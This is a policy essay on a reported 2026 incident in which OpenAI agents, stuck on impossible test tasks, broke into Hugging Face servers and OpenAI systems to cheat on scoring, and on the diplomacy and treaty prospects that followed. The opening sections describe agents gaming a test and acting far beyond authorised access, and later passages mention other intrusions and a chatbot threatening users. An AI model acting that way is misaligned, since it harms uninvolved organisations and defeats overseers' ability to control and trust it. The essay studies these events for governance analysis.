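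Many of the agents were working on tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI says they were mainly searching for answers, whereas METR thinks they were mostly trying to find out how the test would score them. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but still took part.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours, agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. METR understands that this method would have worked. The agents continued for days because they expected a further check on how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one.

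The known harm was limited to computers and data, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 did far more damage. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

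The way the attack happened alarmed people more than the damage did. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune (2026)). Unlike a criminal gang, which wants something from its victim, these agents were trying to pass a test and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning shot "might be the last one we get".

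### An investigation on the company's terms

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion the next day and announced this on 21 July. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the people who led the response to an earlier security problem in July did not understand what those signs meant.

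Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI and three outsiders it invited in, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outsiders published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which left out the earlier problems in training and most of the later break-in at OpenAI itself. It could also remove non-public information, although METR says the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted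 about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

That is unusually frank, and the totals are probably about right, but the reasons for the agents' behaviour are less certain. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, but the outsiders could not check this because training was outside their scope.

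The difference would matter to anyone drafting a rule. Governments might respond to weak containment by setting standards for how companies isolate their tests, but if training taught the model to behave like this, they might want limits on training, which companies would resist much harder. METR has called for independent investigations of such causes, including whether a company's planned remedies would work, and concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). When diplomats met in September, they had a good account of what had happened, but the explanation of why it happened came mostly from the company.

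Further disclosures made it harder to dismiss the attack as a fluke. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. Later in September, OpenAI said that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. As far as is known, these incidents also did little damage.

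### Pauses and a voluntary accord

The companies reacted first. OpenAI locked away the model behind the attack and delayed its most advanced training. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

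The companies lost something by pausing, but each decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. On 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk. Later that month it paused again, this time halting much of the training and testing of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a successor planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

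On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Bringing in evaluators was the only one of the three proposals that a company could carry out alone. Coordination would have needed competitors' consent, and a few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

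Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The council can bind every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540. But the United States can veto its resolutions, and Trump had already said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far more capable than people. The accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

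The accord goes further than the June order's voluntary testing scheme, because an auditor could examine how a company works as well as its finished models. But a company that broke its promise would risk only embarrassment. The accord also leaves out Chinese companies, so it does not remove the argument that restraint would let China catch up.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Trump also invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) projected four meetings that year. The agreement, invitation and projection all came before the attack on Hugging Face.

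US treasury secretary Scott Bessent focused on an incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House announced the result late on 25 September. Its fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

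Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

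Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this from the same interview, one in which humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another in which no "major military operation" starts without human involvement. The first commitment is much broader, because an army makes thousands of decisions in an operation that a general has approved once.

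In either version, the understanding is broader than the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, since the American military says that people made the final decisions there. It also seems inconsistent with the outcome of the talks on autonomous weapons. The conference in Geneva was in its last hours on the day Bessent gave his interview, and it ended without a commitment to binding rules.

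The leaders' own accounts are vaguer than Bessent's. China's foreign ministry said Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not discussed a definition, as relayed by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

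Trump's two statements are less contradictory than they look, because he can accept a promise between two leaders, which he can interpret for himself, while refusing rules that other governments would help write and enforce. This position leaves little room for a binding agreement with verification.

### What the incident channel would do

By mid-November the channel seems to have been mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it on 12 November as still under development. Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*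 (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the September announcement had also left unclear which incidents would count and what the two sides would tell each other.

Some people have compared the channel to the hotline of 1963. Like the hotline, it was easy to agree on because it limits nothing. The two governments also announced it quickly, 66 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, while the hotline took about eight months after the missile crisis.

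The hotline fixed slow communication between governments, which had been a problem in the missile crisis but was not the problem in July 2026. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until 19 July, and a channel between governments would not have helped it notice the attack sooner. Washington could hardly have warned Beijing before then, and two days later anyone could read about it.

The channel would have been more useful if the agents had broken into a Chinese bank or power company. Chinese officials might have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate American attack, and American officials could have used the channel to correct them quickly. But the Chinese would have needed a reason to believe the message. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the same channel to blame a runaway AI, and it might be hard to tell the two cases apart without logs that no company or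 intelligence agency would want to hand over. The 1963 hotline connected leaders who could at least see many of each other's forces. Exchanging test methods in advance might help a little, because each side would learn what the other's models can do.

The early-warning convention that followed Chernobyl is perhaps a better model than the hotline, because it specifies what a country must report, to whom and when. Nothing public shows that the United States and China have agreed on these points for AI.

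### How much the attack explains

The attack clearly changed what OpenAI did. The company says it strengthened its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, because of what Astra could do, so Astra alone might have led to some of the same precautions.

Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI specifically over the breach, but other events of those months only look like consequences of it. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies became public on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, but researchers had been giving such warnings for years, and models were improving fast enough to prompt new ones without any attack.

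| Response | What existed before the attack | Sign that the attack mattered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and safeguards | voluntary safety policies | OpenAI names it as one of two reasons |
| White House accord | voluntary testing scheme of June | timing and subject |
| US–China dialogue | agreement in May to hold one | little, since the agreement came first |
| Incident channel | talks on best practices | its focus on each country's own models |
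| Shenzhen understanding | 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | timing only |

The diplomacy is the hardest development to attribute to the attack. The attack cannot have caused the September summit, because Trump had set the date in May. It also did not put AI on the agenda, since officials had already linked the May discussions to Anthropic's Mythos model. The understanding on military decisions also has an earlier origin. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that the two countries were already facing calls to discuss the safe military use of AI before the Beijing summit.

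China's position does not seem to have changed much. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. Nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face could have known until four days later that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In November Xi was still asking for much the same thing. The attack was also an American company's accident with an American victim, so it gave China no grievance like the one Chernobyl gave Sweden.

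The attack's most plausible effect was on the incident channel. In May, the two governments had discussed how to keep criminals and other groups from exploiting powerful models. By autumn, Bessent was describing warnings about serious incidents involving each country's own models. A government has more need for such warnings after watching 700 agents attack a company without orders than when it worries only about hackers. This inference rests on the subject and the timing. Officials might have proposed a hotline anyway, since the idea is easy to borrow from the Cold War.

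The publicly stated reasons for the talks do not show whether the attack prompted them. The fact sheet's sentences on the dialogue and the channel do not mention any incident, and in the parts of his speech that The Straits Times reported, Bessent spoke generally of shared risks and misunderstanding. Instructions to the negotiators, or a statement by one of them that the attack had changed the American position, would be much stronger evidence than the order of events.

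If the attack changed American officials' views, it did so only on communication. In September, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. On that view, an AI incident can be a reason to build better AI faster, much as the Soviet atomic bomb was a reason for the United States to build a more powerful one.

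### A first step, or only more talk

People who see the channel as the start of arms control can point to 1963, when the hotline came less than two months before the test ban. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts thought the new dialogue might matter more than the summit's trade deals. Analysts consulted by CBS News saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Officials who already know each other can also act faster in a later crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), whose title suggests this argument, says that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

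This argument deserves some weight, because improving an existing channel is easier than creating a new one. The arrangement could grow in stages, as the Montreal Protocol did. The governments could later define what counts as an incident, then make reporting mandatory, then agree on which behaviours a model must never show.

But the hotline did not lead to the test ban, for which negotiators already had a draft. Nobody has published a comparable draft from the US–China dialogue, and Kratsios has already said what he does not want it to lead to. The Montreal Protocol began with production cuts, which go much further than an exchange of views.

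Sceptics conclude that alarm without mass harm produces only talks and voluntary promises. According to a CNN analysis written during the September summit and reported in Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*, the summit was unlikely to produce anything like the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. Its examples of what an equivalent would contain included limits on AI development and openness between the two countries' industries. Neither the September announcement nor the reported understanding in Shenzhen contains such a measure.

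The sceptics are right about what governments have agreed so far, but their explanation, the lack of mass harm, is weaker. Trump says he objects to guardrails because they would make the United States lose its lead, and he could make the same objection after an attack that killed people. The July attack was too mild to show whether he would.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. This meeting was not a response to the attack either. On 1 July, ten days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The summit is unlikely to produce wider rules, because the United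 States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two governments could still use the meeting to agree on what counts as an incident and who would answer an alert, since neither step would require anyone to stop developing AI.

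## What kind of AI incident could produce a treaty

The attack on Hugging Face led only to talks and voluntary promises, but it did little damage, so we cannot tell from it what a worse AI incident would lead to. The older cases are a better guide. The table measures the time from the shock to the outcome. Where there was no shock, it measures from the first serious proposal or the start of talks.

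| Rule | Shock beforehand | Binding? | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | yes | 9 months | all tests except underground ones |
| Accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | yes | 5 months | early warning, voluntary help |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | ozone hole | yes | 28 months | half of CFC production |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Chernobyl | yes | 8 years | general principles |
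| Health regulations, 2005 | SARS | yes | 2 years | reporting of outbreaks |
| Amended health regulations, 2024 | COVID-19 | yes | over 4 years | new alert level, oversight |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | not yet | over 5 years to adoption | vaccine sharing unfinished |
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | Hiroshima | no | talks stalled within 2 years | whole atomic industry |
| Emergency convention, 1981–84 | Three Mile Island | no | 5 years | voluntary guidelines |
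| Germ-weapons inspections, 2001 | anthrax letters | no | talks suspended after 2 months | declared laboratories |
| UN cyber report, 2017 | WannaCry | no | talks failed after 6 weeks | how the law applies to states |
| Reactor amendment, 2015 | Fukushima | no | 4 years | non-binding declaration |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Hugging Face attack | no | under 3 months | warnings between two states |
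| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | none | yes | about 18 months | no military activity |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | none | yes | almost 5 years | no nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | none | yes | 4 years | germ weapons, no inspections |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | none | yes | 22 years | use and transfer |
| Plastics treaty | none | no | talks since 2022 | not agreed |
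| Autonomous weapons rules | none widely recognised | no | talks since 2014 | not agreed |

About half of the shocks in the table led to a binding rule, but the true share is probably lower, because crises that led nowhere are easier to forget. Several rows are also debatable. Negotiators were already working on a test ban and on ozone before the shocks, and someone else might credit the anthrax letters with Resolution 1540. The comparison can still suggest what the successes had in common that the failures lacked.

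### What separates the successes from the failures

In most of the successful cases, harm or fear reached governments whose consent mattered. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, travellers carried SARS to several countries, and the missile crisis frightened the two leaders who later agreed on the test ban. By contrast, the bombing of Hiroshima did not harm the United States or the Soviet Union. But COVID-19 killed people almost everywhere, and the anthrax letters struck the country that was blocking inspections, so shared harm is not enough.

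Agreement on the cause of an incident also helps, but it doesn't have to be complete. Experts drafted the Chernobyl conventions before the Soviet Union had explained the accident, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Governments need to accept only the parts of the explanation that the rule depends on. A duty to warn requires very little agreement about the cause, while a ban on a particular way of training AI would need good evidence that this training causes the harm.

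Of the binding rules covered here, only the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions came within a year of a shock, and both had a forum and something close to a draft. The germ-weapons talks also had a 218-page text, and Switzerland had a treaty to amend after Fukushima, but neither effort produced binding rules that quickly. A draft saves time once governments are willing to agree, but it does little to persuade them.

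The proposals that succeeded and those that failed differ most in how much they asked of governments. Governments accepted a duty to warn of nuclear accidents, a ban on nuclear tests that they could move underground, and a ban on orbital bombs for which they had little use. They refused to hand over their atomic industries, admit inspectors to biological laboratories or commit to upgrading old reactors. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception. It asked a lot because many industries used CFCs, but the largest producer expected to profit from the substitutes.

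This reasoning can become circular, because anyone can say after a government refuses a treaty that the sacrifice must have been too great. We can partly avoid this by looking beforehand at what each government would have to give up. Giving up a weapon on order, a secret laboratory or a lead over a rival is a large sacrifice, and this is usually visible in advance. By that standard, most limits on advanced AI would require large sacrifices from the United States and China, while a duty to report accidents would require only a small one.

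### Where the published conditions disagree

Researchers and campaigners have published at least three lists of conditions for an effective warning shot. One list, based on cases from Three Mile Island to COVID-19, consists of clear attribution, existing institutions, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and ready-made solutions.

Wilkinson and colleagues have four factors. Someone has to frame the event as a shared threat, and someone with recognised authority has to be able to decide quickly. There must also be an institution that can put the decisions into effect, and the main players' incentives must be aligned well enough for the changes to last. (Their conclusion adds technical innovations as a fifth.)

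People who want to halt work on superintelligence have a more demanding test. The event would have to be likely, come early enough to act on, and be vivid, sudden and surprising. The public would also have to see AI as the cause and turn against further AI development, and a policy would have to be ready.

The lists differ on who has to be harmed. The case-based list requires harm in several countries. In a separate list of promising crises, Wilkinson and colleagues prefer harm that affects all the major powers equally, because then nobody can claim an advantage or shift the blame. The superintelligence test has no requirement about where the victims live, and an event could pass it without killing anyone.

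Wilkinson and colleagues base their preference largely on the financial crisis of 2007–08, when all the major economies had failing banks and frozen credit at once. Assets lost more than $2 trillion in value. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and governments set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the financial system. Regulators also agreed on Basel III, which sets rules on how much capital banks must hold. But neither the board nor Basel III rests on a treaty, since the board's charter creates no legal obligations and Basel III binds banks only after their own country has adopted it. The crisis with the most evenly shared harm produced standards, whereas Chernobyl, whose damage was very uneven, led to two treaties within five months and contributed to a third in 1994.

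Wilkinson and colleagues expect the most comprehensive rules to follow a broad economic or infrastructure crisis, but think a narrow technical crisis is easier to coordinate on quickly. Both could be true, but campaigners would then need a different treaty text for each kind of crisis.

The case-based list requires unambiguous evidence of the incident's cause, while the superintelligence test requires only that people believe AI was responsible, rightly or wrongly. The stricter condition seems more realistic for a treaty. A mistaken belief might be enough to change one country's law, but other governments' experts would challenge it in negotiations.

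The most important disagreement is about what counts as success. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence needs an event that turns people against AI development, so for them a treaty on sharing incident reports would be close to a failure, though it would be a success by the other two lists. This disagreement is probably the main reason people who use the superintelligence test are gloomier and think it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever work.

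None of these lists pays enough attention to what governments are being asked to accept. Whether governments have "aligned incentives" depends on the proposed rule as well as the political moment. In autumn 1986, governments at the International Atomic Energy Agency had interests aligned enough to agree on early warning but not on reactor inspections.

### Three hypothetical incidents

If an AI system shut down electricity grids in several countries and engineers needed a week to regain control, people would certainly notice. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than the attackers' technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's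 grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security world.

At first, grid operators might report different causes, such as a faulty update or a foreign attack. If investigators then traced the failure to one country's AI system, the others would have a grievance like Sweden's in 1986. The most likely treaty would require governments to warn one another and share technical data. The European Union might also require power companies to keep a way to switch such systems off, well before the rest of the world agreed to anything similar.

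A treaty requiring governments to warn each other of AI incidents would probably take longer than the five months it took to agree on a nuclear one after Chernobyl, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA and the UN's new AI bodies cannot make rules. Even the 1997 landmine treaty, which willing governments negotiated outside the usual forum, took 14 months. A limit on how capable AI may become is unlikely. After a blackout, power companies that depended on the AI system would want it repaired, and AI companies would offer better AI to protect the grid. If the blackout had not affected the United States or China, neither would have much reason to accept a limit.

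Suppose someone uses an AI model to help create a disease that kills several million people. This would do the most harm of the three incidents, but it may be the least likely to lead to limits on AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and here investigators would also have to show that an AI model had given important help. The company that ran the model might have records of the conversations, but it might also have deleted them or decide not to share them. If the culprit had used a model that anyone can download, there might be no records.

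Governments would meanwhile be busy with hospitals and vaccines, and they would probably want AI to help. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how AI companies might argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the attacker had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter one would have noticed.

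A binding rule would most likely restrain private people and companies, as Resolution 1540 did. The UN Security Council could, for example, order every country to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers. International inspections of government laboratories are unlikely, for much the same reasons the United States gave in 2001. International limits on AI models are also unlikely, though individual countries might restrict downloadable ones.

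Countries might fail to agree on even a narrow rule with few drawbacks. Before COVID-19, some experts already wanted to restrict gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a ban would have sacrificed little, because few researchers do the riskiest work and its benefits are negligible, though some virologists would dispute the claim about benefits. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, but there had been almost no global coordination. This is an exception to the pattern of governments accepting small requests. Disagreement about what caused the pandemic probably explains much of it, along with the bitter politics that followed.

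Finally, suppose that a military AI system mistakes an exercise near Taiwan for an attack. American and Chinese forces prepare to fire, and an officer realises the mistake with minutes to spare. Nobody dies, but the two governments whose consent matters most are frightened. They already have a 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons and a planned incident channel. The most likely result is a working channel, advance notice of exercises, and rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made a binding agreement of this sort for their warships in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters at sea. The United States and China might also make their 2024 statement binding, since neither says it wants a machine to decide on a launch.

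A ban on using AI to choose targets is unlikely, because both militaries want this capability and neither could check the other's software without seeing the code. Each might also suspect that the supposed malfunction was deliberate. The two governments could keep the near miss secret, which might make a quiet deal easier but would leave the public with no reason to press for more. The comparison with 1962 may be too hopeful, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had four years of test ban talks to return to.

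### Reasons not to rely on an incident

An incident may come too late to produce a treaty. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. Governments might then fix that system's faults and let the race to superintelligence continue. By then, hospitals, banks and armies might also depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would seem worse than risking another accident.

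If dangerous AI abilities appear gradually rather than suddenly, an early accident could lead to reporting rules and inspections that governments later extend. People can also use a shock for a purpose that has little to do with its cause. Some American officials had wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they used the attacks to justify doing so. People who already wanted a ban on superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same way, but so might people who already wanted to build AI faster.

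Companies may also explain an incident away as a fault they have fixed. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Gwern recounts in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that Microsoft kept adjusting the chatbot, and that the threats became a joke because everyone knew it could not carry them out.

Gwern argues that the idea of a "warning shot" is circular. An event that does serious harm is a disaster. If an event does no harm, some people see a narrow escape and others see proof that the system is safe, so they can disagree about whether it was a warning shot. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore only promising to be convinced by "an event which convinces me of that risk".

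Even serious harm might not convince sceptics that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a forecasting exercise involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sceptics put the chance of one at about 0.10 per cent. They said that a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only to 0.25 per cent. But they might still support rules against such incidents, including rules to make power grids safer, because the case for those rules doesn't depend on a risk of human extinction.

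Governments could avoid the circularity by naming the event and the response beforehand. They might agree that if an AI system copies itself out of a company's computers without permission, the company must stop training new models until outside investigators have reported. A company could still dispute whether this had happened, but would find it harder to claim that the incident didn't matter.

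Near misses sometimes help to tighten rules. In a catalogue of past warning signs, the research group AI Impacts describes the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure but says the accident reinforced safety regulations that were already increasing. Those regulations were American, though, so they did not require Soviet consent.

An incident involving two rivals could lead them to blame each other and race harder. Hiroshima intensified the arms race, and Sputnik is a milder example. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Governments can also race and agree to limits at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed the test ban and went on building missiles. A joint investigation might at least prevent misplaced blame, but only if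 both sides opened records that they would normally keep secret, which China refused to do after COVID-19.

Some people who fear advanced AI say they hope for a bad incident. The obvious objection is that people would suffer or die, which AI safety is supposed to prevent. Hoping for an incident is also poor strategy. Suppose an AI system running intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story. If nobody has explained beforehand why an AI might do such a thing, the deaths may not change many minds. Campaigners would therefore have to do the same patient persuasion whether or not a disaster was coming.

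It makes more sense to look for events that draw unusual attention, whether or not they cause harm. Examples include the release of ChatGPT and the Chinese sales leaflet for a blinding laser.

### What is worth preparing in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues call preparation for a crisis second-best, because they would prefer governments to agree on rules beforehand. They recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements made of separate modules, so diplomats could choose those that fit the crisis. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs, gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. A full draft existed years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. This is a good argument for drafting early, but not for expecting a disaster to get the draft adopted, since no sudden disaster preceded the amendment. Its supporters could also build on a successful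 existing treaty, which AI does not have.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments can draft such texts before settling enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty. That would make drafting easier, but agreements often fail on these questions. Governments postponed the annex on pathogens in 2025 and were still arguing about it in December 2026.

A treaty text drafted in advance is therefore most useful where few disputes remain, as with a duty to report AI incidents. Diplomats could define an incident, list what a report must contain and choose who receives it, without limiting anyone's right to build AI. The 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents did much the same, and negotiators turned them into a treaty after Chernobyl.

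Expert bodies are harder to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal powers in a crisis and to form cross-border teams. The institutes are the obvious candidates because they already test models and have agreements with leading companies. But the teams would probably start among allies, such as the G7 or Five Eyes intelligence partners. They might find a fault quickly, but Beijing would have little reason to believe them if they blamed a Chinese system. After Chernobyl, the IAEA was useful partly because the Soviet Union belonged to it. A body with Chinese members would take longer to set up, but Chinese and Western scientists have been meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023.

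Officials can stay in contact and practise with invented crises at little expense. But they can only pass on what they know, and they could not have known the source of the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI did. Wilkinson and colleagues also want companies to set up emergency channels to their own governments, and those channels should probably come first.

Some campaigners want an explanation and a policy demand ready for the first 72 hours after an incident, because people tend to keep believing the first plausible account in the news. But if they rush to blame AI for a blackout and investigators later trace it to a faulty electrical transformer, fewer people will believe them next time.

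Regular reporting might be safer. In experiments on climate data, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw more urgency in a record of whether a lake froze each winter than in a temperature curve. Similarly, people might find it harder to get used to a public list of AI systems that had crossed a few agreed thresholds than to a stream of separate warnings.

Most of this preparation could be useful even if no disaster happens, as the ICRC's expert meetings on blinding lasers were.
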